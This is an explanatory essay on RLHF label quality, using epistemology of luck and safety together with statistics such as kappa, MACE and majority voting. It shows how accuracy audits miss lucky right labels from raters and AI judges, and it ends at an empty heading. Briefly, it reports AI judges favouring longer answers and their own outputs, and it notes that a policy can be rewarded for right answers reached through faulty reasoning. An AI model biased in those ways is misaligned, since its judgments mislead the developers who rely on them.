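# Separating lucky accuracy from warranted judgment in human feedback for AI training

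## How raters and AI judges produce labels, and what makes a right label lucky

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI language models on people's judgments of the models' responses. Developers use it, along with other methods, to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions. A *label* is a recorded judgment, such as which of two responses is better or whether an answer is correct. Labels come from *raters*, who are people, and *AI judges*, which are language models.

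Developers commonly check raters and AI judges with an *accuracy audit*, which counts how many labels match answers the developers already trust. The audit counts a matching label the same way whether the judge had a good reason for it, a bad reason or no reason at all. A right label has *warrant* when it is right because of the judge's competence and not by luck. Philosophers have studied this difference since Plato, but little of their work concerns labels, and most machine-learning research on labels doesn't draw on it. Links between the two fields therefore rest largely on analogy, and an analogy is useful here only if it suggests something to measure.

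### From two responses to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a basic recipe with three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, which scores any response. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the *policy*, so that its responses earn higher scores.

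In a constructed example, a user asks whether water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level. The model writes two responses: "No, water boils at 100 °C everywhere" and "Yes, at 3,000 metres it boils at about 90 °C." A rater reads both and marks the "yes" response as better. When several raters judge the same pair, developers combine their labels, for instance by majority rule. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, lists this step separately because it involves choices of its own.

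The reward model learns from many such pairs through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one response to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given prompt x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two responses. If the "yes" response scores 2 and the "no" response scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a judge prefers "yes". Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, since only the difference counts. Training minimises a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave the rater's label. The penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose "yes" and 1.31 if the rater chose "no", in which case training moves the two scores closer together.

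The calculation uses only the rater's choice of response. The penalty is still 0.31 whether she knew the physics, tossed a coin or liked the longer answer. Some developers ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce the answer to "chosen" and "rejected". Meta included the strength of preference as an extra term in the formula for Llama 2, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Leaving out preference strength discards information that an auditor would want, because a weak preference is one of the few outward signs that a rater may be guessing.

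AI judges now do part of the raters' work. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model compares two responses under a written list of principles, and its preferences replace human labels on harmlessness. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reports that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarization and dialogue at much lower cost, though many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI-generated preference data performs comparably to human data, but the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

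High agreement with humans on ordinary material evidently does not rule out that an AI judge relies on the wrong features, in which case some of its right labels may be lucky. In its review of earlier work, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) notes that GPT-4, a 2023 model, agreed with human preferences about as often as humans agreed with one another. It also notes that AI judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own outputs. It cites a finding that judges of harmfulness can perform close to chance on material from red-teaming, the deliberate attempt to draw harmful output from a model.

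For some tasks, an automatic checker replaces both people and AI judges. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with a stored solution, or run code against tests. Developers call training on these checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert and colleagues coined the term in the autumn of 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made the method popular soon afterwards. Even with a sound checker, the policy can reach the right final answer by luck, through faulty reasoning, and a check of the final answer alone will reward it.

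### Right without knowing

Bertrand Russell gave the standard example of a true belief that falls short of knowledge. Someone looks at a stopped clock, assumes it is running, and reads the right time only because they happened to look when its hands were correct. Russell (1959) wrote in *My Philosophical Development* that such a person has "a true belief as to the time, but not knowledge". A Cambridge University Press blog post traces the example to Russell's *Human Knowledge* (1948) and gives a version in which the clock stopped at 9:12 yesterday and a passer-by looks at it at 9:12 today.

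A rater might always prefer the response that appears second on the screen. This rater labels the boiling-water pair correctly because the "yes" response comes second, but gets the next pair wrong because the better response comes first. If the software shuffles the order properly, the rater is right about half the time. If a fault puts the better response second in 80% of a batch, the rater scores 80% on that batch without judging any of the responses. The rater is like Russell's stopped clock, and the developer who reads the label is like the passer-by, who sees a correct reading but can't see the mechanism.

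A true belief held on good grounds can still fall short of knowledge. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) showed this with counterexamples to the traditional analysis, which defined knowledge as justified true belief. In one of them, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself gets the job and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His conclusion is true and he had strong evidence for it, but the evidence was about Jones's pocket rather than his own.

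A rater can be in Smith's position. Suppose she has read in a normally dependable textbook that cold air lowers the boiling point of water. She reasons that mountains are cold, so she marks "yes" when asked whether water boils at a lower temperature there. Her label is right and her grounds are reasonable, but the real cause is low air pressure, and the same reasoning would lead her to mislabel a pair about a freezing seaport.

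A rater can be right by luck even without relying on a false premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) retells a case from Alvin Goldman in which Henry drives through a county full of barn façades that look real from the road. Henry looks at the one real barn and correctly believes it is a barn. His eyes work and he has inferred nothing from a falsehood, yet most readers deny that he knows. Similarly, a rater might trust a response because it cites a plausible journal article, in a batch where nearly all such citations are invented but this one happens to be genuine. Her habit of trusting plausible citations might work well elsewhere, but it is unreliable in this batch.

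### Guesses, cues and honest errors

A *lucky guess* is a right label given with no basis. For example, a rater clicks "yes" on the boiling-water pair without reading it, and "yes" happens to be right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of a card player who correctly guesses the top card of a shuffled euchre deck, a 1 in 32 chance. A rater guessing between two responses has a 1 in 2 chance of being right, so lucky guesses are far more common in paired comparisons than the philosophers' examples would suggest.

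A *lucky cue* is a feature that yields right labels only because it happens to correlate with the right answer in the sample. Here the rater picks "yes" because it is the longer response. Lambert lists length, formatting, the opening words of a response and flattery of the user among the things that influence preference data. Unlike a guesser, a rater who follows a cue has a consistent method, so she can be right on hundreds of items in a row as long as the longer response is also the better one.

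An *honest error* is a wrong label from a rater who tried to judge the matter and had some ability to do so. This rater knows that air pressure affects boiling, but gets the direction backwards and marks "no". An accuracy audit scores her label as wrong and the other two raters' labels as right.

A rater can have the knowledge to judge a pair of answers well and still base her label on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and concludes that it is dangerous because a black cat crossed the street. Philosophers say Ingrid has *propositional* justification, meaning that good reasons are available to her, but lacks *doxastic* justification, because her belief does not rest on those reasons. The same is true of a rater with a physics degree who judges two physics answers by their length. Testing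 her physics would show that she could have judged the answers well, but not whether she did.

A rater can also answer correctly from memory while believing they are guessing. In a case from the philosopher Colin Radford, Albert takes a history quiz, thinks he is guessing, and answers most questions correctly because he once learned the dates and still remembers them. Philosophers disagree about whether Albert knows the answers. Either way, a rater's report of guessing is useful evidence that the label was lucky, but it is not proof.

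### Luck in the evidence and luck in the answer

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. In an example from Mylan Engel, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bank teller looks up just as a robber's mask slips and recognises the bank's president. She was lucky to see his face, but her belief was not true by luck once she had seen it, so she knows who the robber is. Engel calls this *evidential* luck. He contrasts it with *veritic* luck, where a belief is true by accident given the evidence the person has, and he holds that only veritic luck prevents knowledge.

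A rater has evidential luck with the boiling-water pair if she happened to watch a mountaineering film the night before and learned from it why tea brews badly at altitude. That luck is no reason to discount her label. Peter Unger had earlier pointed out that a person can also know something despite being lucky to be alive or to have kept the abilities that knowledge requires. An audit that tried to remove all chance from labelling would throw out good labels along with bad ones.

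The border is not fully settled. In a case from Gilbert Harman, Jill reads an accurate newspaper report of an assassination and misses the false denial that everyone else has seen on television. Engel thinks she knows about the assassination, but Hamid Vahid disagrees because she could easily have lost her justification by turning on the television. Vahid's principle would also imply that the teller doesn't know who robbed the bank, since she could just as easily have been looking down at the cash drawer. That seems wrong, which is a good reason to side with Engel.

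Engel defines veritic luck by the person's evidence, which an auditor can rarely inspect. Duncan Pritchard defines it by how the person formed the belief, and asks whether beliefs formed that way would have been false in nearly all similar circumstances. Pritchard's version is easier to apply to raters because a developer can give the same rater similar items and check the labels.

### What a label can be right about

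For the boiling-water pair, a fact determines which label is right. Many other labels concern tone, offensiveness or politics, where one has to argue that such a fact exists. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play in RLHF, and "right" means something different in each.

In the *extension* model, raters try to answer as the system's designers would. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A rater can match the designers' opinion by luck, so a label can still be lucky. But a label only has to match that opinion to be right, so if the designers believed that water boils at 100 °C everywhere, a label that agreed with them would be right.

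On the *evidence* model, raters give designers independent grounds for believing something, and designers who ignore those grounds act irrationally. Coyne's example is whether a model has stated a medication dosage correctly. The idea of luck is clearest here, because the correct dosage doesn't depend on the rater or the designer.

Evidence can also concern what a community thinks, such as whether people find it offensive when a model reproduces offensive words from popular songs. Coyne notes that a rater may be good at detecting community opinion or may simply belong to a representative sample. A rater who judges what others think can be right by luck, but a member of the sample who reports her own reaction cannot, just as a poll respondent cannot be lucky about which candidate she prefers.

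On the *authority* model, raters' judgments count because the raters are a random or representative group, something like a small legislature, whose decisions the designers have agreed to accept. Coyne assigns to this model the question of whether an AI system should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Although there is a fact about who won, there may be no independent truth about what the system should do, in which case a label can't be right by luck. A rater who clicks without reading still does something wrong, but it is the same kind of wrong as voting without reading the ballot. The raters' authority also has limits, since a ruling on what is harmful must at least be a reasonable view of harmfulness.

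These differences limit what an accuracy audit can mean. Trusted answers written by the designers suit the extension model, but they suit the evidence model only as far as the designers know the facts. Coyne advises against using them where raters represent a population or exercise authority, because developers then need to record disagreement among raters as well. Asking whether a label is lucky therefore makes good sense for mathematics, code and factual claims. It also makes sense for designers' policies and estimates of public opinion if one names the target, but it may not make sense for contested questions of value.

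A single label often mixes several of these. InstructGPT raters were told to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but not whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Helpfulness alone combines correctness with coherence, complexity and verbosity. A rater who prefers the "no" response because it is brief may have made a mistake about physics or a fair choice about style, and the recorded label is the same either way. Coyne recommends collecting judgments on each quality separately. An auditor who wants to count lucky labels needs at least these separate judgments, because the share of overall preferences that are right is undefined until someone decides what question the raters were answering.

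## What an accuracy audit shows and what it hides

To audit accuracy, developers usually place *gold questions* (items whose answers they already trust) among the ordinary items, set a pass mark, compare a sample of labels with those of experts or other raters, and remove raters who do badly. Dataset papers from 2025 and 2026 give examples of this practice.

### Gold questions, pass marks and removals

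Many gold questions test only whether a rater is paying attention. For the preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries compared responses from a language model. In the training phase, 9.4% of their tasks were attention tests with a single relevant response. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The organisers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. A group of 500 raters could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of its tests. In the main phase, the organisers requested written reasons for 28% of labels and audited them. Altogether they removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

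Other projects use similar tests. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) used two gold recordings in each set of tasks, chosen so that any attentive listener would recognise the emotion. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes checks using answers that were written for the wrong prompt, had their words in reverse order or were missing up to a third of their characters. After the organisers removed people who repeatedly failed, average accuracy on these checks was over 97%.

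That figure shows that the raters were reading. A rater who knows no physics could pass all of these checks and still have to guess whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Easy checks make sense for *Cultivating Pluralism*, because its raters reported their own preferences, which can't be compared with a trusted answer. They reveal much less when the label concerns a fact.

Comparison with experts is a harder test, but how hard depends on the scoring rule. For *Play Favorites*, a separate team of experts rated a subset of items three times, and a rater's score counted as accurate if it fell within the range from the experts' lowest score to their highest. Suppose the experts give 2, 3 and 5 on a five-point scale. Four of the five scores then count as accurate, so a rater who picks a number at random is right 80% of the time.

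Some developers rely on agreement among raters instead of trusted answers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which more than 6,400 raters compared pairs of responses on a six-point scale. Each pair received three to five labels. The team kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. Agreement among the remaining labels, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.890, where 1 is perfect. The team attributes this partly to the filtering.

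Filtering of this kind raises agreement whether or not the raters know anything. On a two-way choice, any five labels include at least three that are the same, so five people tossing coins would reach perfect agreement once someone kept the three most similar labels. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, but 0.890 was still calculated from labels that the team had selected for agreeing. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point about removing whole raters. Dropping the rater who disagrees most always improves agreement, until only one rater is left and agreement is trivially perfect.

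Careful projects therefore look for other signs before they remove anyone. *PhyGround* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning in video models, cut its raters from 459 to 352 using four signals, including how far a rater's scores were from other raters' scores and whether the rater habitually gave identical scores on every question about a video. It did not remove raters for disagreement alone, because honest raters are sometimes stricter or more lenient than their peers. *SessionIntentBench* (2025) reports excluding raters who overwhelmingly favoured one option, such as one who chose option B on 5,540 of 7,644 questions.

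These screens catch careless habits that leave a pattern in the recorded labels. Always picking the longer response leaves no such pattern, because the longer response is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right.

The trusted answers can also be doubtful. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) used eight reward models as the standard for Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset. Three or fewer models supported the human label in more than 25% of cases. Three new raters then judged a small sample. Among labels that no model supported and that the new raters also voted against, 64% were clear mistakes. The rest involved matters of taste, different standards, or two bad responses, so counting every mismatch as an error would have been unfair to many of the original raters.

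### How much of a score can be guessing

Suppose a rater knows the answer to a share k of two-way questions and tosses a coin on the rest. The expected accuracy is:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2

An accuracy of 80% means that k is 60%. Out of 100 labels, the rater knows 60 and guesses 40, and about 20 of those guesses are right. So a quarter of the 80 right labels are lucky. The lucky share is 11% at 90% accuracy and 43% at 70%. Offering more options lowers it considerably. If a rater scores 80% with four equally tempting options, only about 8% of the right labels are lucky.

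Short audits add a second kind of luck, since the score varies by chance. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10 gold questions, someone who guesses every answer has a 5.5% chance of passing, and a rater whose true accuracy is 80% has a 32% chance of failing. Requiring 16 out of 20 cuts the guesser's chance of passing to 0.6%, and requiring 40 out of 50 cuts it to about 1 in 80,000.

Fifty questions are therefore enough to exclude pure guessing, but they measure accuracy imprecisely. A score of 40 out of 50 has a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If the rater either knows each answer or guesses, the share known could be from 34% to 78%, and the share of right labels that were lucky could be from about an eighth to about a half. Even with 160 right out of 200, the interval for accuracy is 74% to 85%.

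### Three raters with the same score

Adding gold questions narrows the interval around a rater's accuracy but doesn't show how the rater chose between answers. Three hypothetical raters each have a true accuracy of exactly 80% in the audit. They compare pairs of factual answers, which the software shows in random order.

Rater A judges every pair on its merits and makes random errors on 20% of them. Rater B knows which response is better in 60% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. Rater C picks the longer response, which is better in 80% of the audited pairs. The developers then send all three raters a new batch, in which the longer response is better in only 30% of pairs.

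| Rater | Accuracy in the audit | Right labels in the audit that are lucky | Accuracy on the new batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: judges every pair, slips on 20% | 80% | None | 80% |
| B: knows 60%, guesses the rest | 80% | A quarter | 80% |
| C: picks the longer response | 80% | All | 30% |

B's accuracy stays at 80% only if the new batch has the same share of questions that B can answer. C would do worse than chance on the new batch.

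Probably no real rater is as extreme as C, but real raters show the same tendency. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that, in comparisons of answers to clinical questions, the preferred answers were systematically longer, even where they were no safer.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct test. It asked 51 practising lawyers to judge work on 30 legal tasks. A language model had been told to make each piece excellent, good or intermediate, so the team knew which of two pieces was meant to be better. The lawyers picked that piece 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer piece would have been right 99.3% of the time, so rater C would have scored far higher than the lawyers on this material.

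The team then rewrote the weaker piece in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The excellent pieces' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped the excellent pieces before the change as much as it hurt them afterwards, it accounts for about two thirds of their original advantage over chance. Yang and colleagues caution that this need not all be bias, since a longer legal analysis may contain more substance, and rewriting a piece can change more than its length. Still, the fall makes it unlikely that the original 70.3% measured legal judgment alone.

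A cue can also lose its value without any change in the raters. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines a pool of about 155,000 response pairs in which people preferred the shorter response 40.3% of the time. Always picking the longer one would match their labels in at most 59.7% of pairs. The researchers used TracIn, a method that selects training examples by their estimated influence on a model, to keep a tenth of the pool. In that subset, people preferred the shorter response 80.6% of the time, so the same rule would match at most 19.4% of labels. Someone auditing the full pool would have had little reason to expect this drop.

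Splitting the audit into pairs where the preferred response is longer and pairs where it is shorter would expose C. C would score 100% on one half and 0% on the other, while A would score about 80% on both. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies this check to reward models, reporting accuracy separately for each group. Such a split works only for cues the auditor has thought of, and a rater who follows a confident tone would pass a split by length.

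Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of automatic graders in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that a single accuracy figure, measured before training, predicts only roughly whether training will improve a model.

### What the standard corrections assume

Statisticians have long tried to separate knowledge from chance. The most common tool is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement p₀ with the agreement pₑ that would arise by chance if two raters kept their usual proportions of each label but matched them to items at random:

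κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

In the audit of A, B and C, one of the two "raters" is the answer key. Each response is better half the time, so pₑ is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6 for all three. For B, that happens to equal the share of answers known. It misrepresents A, who never guessed, because the correction in effect treats every error as a failed guess and pairs it with a lucky correct label. A's errors are honest slips. C also gets 0.6, despite knowing nothing about any of the answers.

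Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that a rater and the key each mark 95% of answers as correct, and that they agree on 94% of items. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, and kappa falls to 0.37. Hovy and colleagues found this effect in a word-meaning task where almost all raters were right almost all the time. Raters' average kappa correlated with their true accuracy at only 0.13, compared with 0.81 for plain agreement. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues note in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that kappa also gives credit for "agreements in mistake". Two raters like C agree in this way every time the longer response is wrong.

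Item response theory, which test designers use to score examinations, adds the difficulty of each question. A simple version with a guessing parameter c is:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On a two-way choice, the guessing rate c is normally 0.5, so a rater with almost no ability is right half the time. A rater whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 0.41 is right 80% of the time. The formula assumes that one number captures a rater's ability and that a rater without ability is right only at the fixed guessing rate. Rater C doesn't fit these assumptions, because C's success depends on which response is longer. If length is unrelated to difficulty, C will do as well on hard pairs as on easy ones, which an auditor could notice if the gold questions include both.

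All of this needs an answer key or a second rater to compare with. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, used patient records to show how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. The procedure can start by provisionally treating the majority label on each item as true. It then estimates how often each rater gives each label for each true answer, and uses those rates to revise the probable answers, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable. These two steps repeat until the estimates settle. The method assumes that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed.

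Hovy and colleagues' MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) models guessing explicitly. In their model, a rater gives the true label with probability θ. Otherwise the rater follows a personal habit unrelated to the truth, such as always choosing the first option, and may still be right by chance. In tests on three datasets, the better version of MACE produced estimates of θ that correlated with raters' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for plain agreement.

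Applied to B, with enough good raters to settle the true answers, MACE should find a θ of about 0.6. The probability that B knew the answer behind any particular right label is then:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75

But this probability is the same for all 80 right labels in every 100. MACE can estimate that about 20 of them were lucky but can't identify which ones. To find those, an auditor needs more from B than one label per item, such as repeat tests or stated reasons.

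C is a harder case for MACE. Hovy and colleagues note that their model learns only habits that are uncorrelated with the right label. C's habit of picking the longer response is strongly correlated with the right label in the audited batch, so C also gets a θ of about 0.6, as if C were a knowledgeable rater who sometimes guessed.

Without gold questions, methods based on agreement can even rate C above A. Suppose a panel has two raters like C and one like A. The two Cs always agree, so they always form the majority, and A matches them on 68% of the audited pairs. A Dawid-Skene estimate that starts from the majority would put the Cs' error rate at zero and A's at about a third. On the new batch, A is right on 80% of pairs and the Cs on 30%, but A matches the Cs on only 38%, so A appears to do worse than chance. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) describes the practice of ranking raters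 by their MACE scores and treating the lowest as spammers, which on this panel would remove A, the only rater who was judging the answers.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Developers often collect several labels per item and take the majority, in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. With three independent raters like A, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

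0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If their errors are independent, three 80% raters reach 89.6% accuracy by majority vote, and nine reach 98%. Three raters like C always vote the same way, so their majority stays at 80% in the audit and falls to 30% on the new batch. Three raters like B reach 89.6% if what each one knows is unrelated to what the others know. If all three know the same 60% of answers, they all have to guess on the rest, and their majority stays at 80%.

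AI judges share more of their errors than developers might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items, each already labelled by 100 people. The majority human label served as the trusted answer. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that a panel with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% if its judges had erred independently.

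The size of the loss depends on φ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. A panel of n judges carries roughly this many independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Three raters count as three votes if they are like A, with a φ of 0, but as only one if they are like C, with a φ of 1. Kohli's nine judges had a φ of 0.391, so they counted as 2.18 votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above about 2.6. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the most strongly correlated pair came from Anthropic and Google. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

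Dawid-Skene aggregation didn't solve the problem either. It reached 70.7%, slightly worse than a plain majority vote, as expected when its assumption of independent errors fails. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between responses, the panel scored 92.7%, below the best single judge's 95.5%.

One objection is that many of the language items were ambiguous, so a judge who disagreed with the human majority was not always wrong. Kohli therefore looked separately at 179 items on which at least 80% of people agreed. On those items, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 votes.

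Unanimity is weak evidence that a verdict is correct. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Majority votes also supply many of the answer keys used in audits. *SessionIntentBench*, which concerns the intentions of online shoppers, takes its trusted answers from the majority of three raters. On one of its four tasks, all three agreed on only 4,830 of 14,000 two-option questions, or 34.5%, when random answering would produce 25%. If the raters were equally accurate and erred independently, that rate of agreement implies that each was right about 68% of the time and their majority about 76%. If they relied on a shared cue, the key would be even less accurate, because shared mistakes also produce agreement. Even if their errors were independent, a rater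 who answered every question correctly would score only about 76% in an audit against this key.

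## Whether the rater could easily have been wrong (the safety condition)

An accuracy audit can't show which of rater B's correct labels were lucky guesses. Philosophers' safety condition can be applied to one belief at a time. A belief is *safe* if the person could not easily have been wrong when judging the same way in similar cases. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has an unsafe belief, because they would have been wrong if they had looked a few minutes earlier or later.

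### Three versions of safety

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard are the best-known defenders of the safety condition. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares their versions, which differ in how much error they allow and in which errors count.

Sosa's version is the conditional that if the person were to believe P, P would be true. He applies it to every close case in which the person believes P by the same method, so the belief is unsafe if P is false in even one of those cases.

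Williamson holds that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". He also allows no errors in close cases, but he counts more kinds of error. In one formulation, the person must also avoid false beliefs in similar propositions, held on a similar basis. He thinks people decide which cases are similar partly by asking whether the person knows, so he doesn't offer this as a method for detecting knowledge.

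Pritchard is more tolerant, requiring a true belief in all the very close cases but only in most of the less close ones. The difference comes from his view that luck has degrees. Someone a sniper misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone a sniper misses by a metre, because death was closer. Similarly, a rater who would have chosen the wrong label if the two responses had swapped places is luckier than one who would have gone wrong only on a somewhat different question.

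Williamson defends zero tolerance by pointing out that we wouldn't say a man who was shot had been safe from being shot, however small the risk was. He adds that small risks accumulate, so a person at small risk from each of many gunmen may be at great risk overall. The second point applies to developers, who train on many thousands of labels and will get some wrong ones even from excellent raters. But they can't get labels with no risk of error, so Pritchard's version is easier to use.

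### Close cases and the same method

In the obvious close cases for the clock that stopped at 9:12, the same person looks at it at 9:05 or 9:20 and forms a false belief. All three philosophers therefore agree that the actual belief is unsafe.

That verdict depends on describing the method as "reading this clock". The person would usually be right if the method were "reading a clock", because most clocks work, and always right if it were "reading this clock at 9:12". The problem of how to choose the correct description is called the *generality problem*, and it also arises for theories of competence.

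Pritchard and Williamson both deny that people can always tell which method they are using. A rater may believe she is judging the physics when she is choosing the longer response. An auditor should therefore define the method by what the rater does across cases and treat her description of it as a clue.

### Scoring a label for safety

None of the three philosophers was writing about labels, but their condition suggests a measurement. A developer presents a judgment to the same rater in several forms and calculates the share of right labels:

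safety score = (1/n) × Σ 1(labelⱼ = right answerⱼ)

Here n is the number of presentations, and the term after the summation sign is 1 if label j is right and 0 if it is wrong. Presentations the rater skips don't count toward n, because safety rules out false beliefs but doesn't require a belief in every close case. For example, someone who doesn't see an approaching car because they turned to look at a squirrel has formed no false belief about the car.

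In a constructed example, a rater labels the boiling-water pair in five forms:

| Presentation | Right response | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Same pair, two weeks later | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Responses in the opposite order | "Yes" | "No" |
| Question reworded | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Similar question: does water boil at a lower temperature in La Paz than in Lima? | "Yes" | "Yes" |

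She scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8. Her original label is unsafe on Williamson's version, which allows no errors. It is also unsafe on Pritchard's, because she went wrong when only the positions on the screen had changed, and it is hard to think of a closer case. If her only error had been on La Paz, Pritchard could have excused it because that case is less close.

The rater satisfies Sosa's version of the safety condition, read literally, because it rules out only believing "yes" falsely, and "yes" was true in all five presentations. The score therefore follows the broader versions of safety, which also count a wrong "no" against her.

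Five presentations of an item are weak evidence about its label. A rater who errs in 45% of close cases still has a 5% chance of getting five right in a row. Across many items, though, the extra presentations separate knowledge from guessing quite well. Suppose rater B relabels the 80 correctly labelled items four times, deciding each guess by a new coin toss. B labels the 60 known items correctly every time, but only about one of the 20 lucky guesses is right all four times. Among the items B always labels correctly, the lucky share is 2%, down from a quarter of the original 80.

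Rater A slips at random 20% of the time, so a rule that allows no errors in four more presentations would keep only 41% of A's right labels. Allowing one error would keep 82% of them, but it would also keep about six of B's 20 lucky guesses. These figures assume that slips and guesses are independent from one presentation to the next. A person who remembers an earlier guess may repeat it, so the presentations need to be well spaced.

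Rater C, who picks the longer response, would pass every test that repeats the comparison or swaps the order of the responses. Rewording the responses would expose C's reliance on length only if it changed which one was longer.

The five presentations in the example all have the same right answer, so they test *stability*. This is only part of safety, because the right answer may be different in some close cases. At 9:12, people can read the stopped clock from several angles and be right each time. The fault appears only at another time of day. A rater who prefers every response that begins with "yes" would also score five out of five in the table. To catch this rater, a developer needs to add close cases in which the right answer reverses.

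### How steady human ratings are

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for instability in two existing sets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. It used a language model's numerical representation of each prompt to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. The similarity threshold was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. A pair counted as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

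By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 observations in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure probably overstates the problem, because the observations came from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs one prompt should have received a higher harm rating than the other. For the three pairs that the researchers judged equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29.2% of 281 observations and by more than 30 points in 16.7%.

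Some people in PRISM rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 the rater had formed a preference on the spot from whatever seemed important. They attributed four to measurement faults, such as careless reading, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. The sample is small and includes only inconsistent ratings, so the 25 cases don't imply that 57% of all ratings reflect no real preference.

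One person rated a pair of equivalent prompts very differently for harm, giving 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the gap to wording, but a rater without technical knowledge might also have failed to see that the second request was dangerous. The gap would then reflect ignorance rather than an unstable preference. Either way, the right answer about the first prompt was unsafe in the broad sense, because rephrasing the request was enough to produce a wrong one.

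Inconsistent raters can also change the majority verdicts in a dataset. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model. A person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and high ratings could come from raters who use only the top of the scale. Filtering would then favour severe raters as well as careful ones.

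Many of these ratings concern taste or value, where there may be no right answer and so the safety condition may not apply. For these ratings, the study shows how stable they are but can't show how often they are right.

### Consistency in AI models

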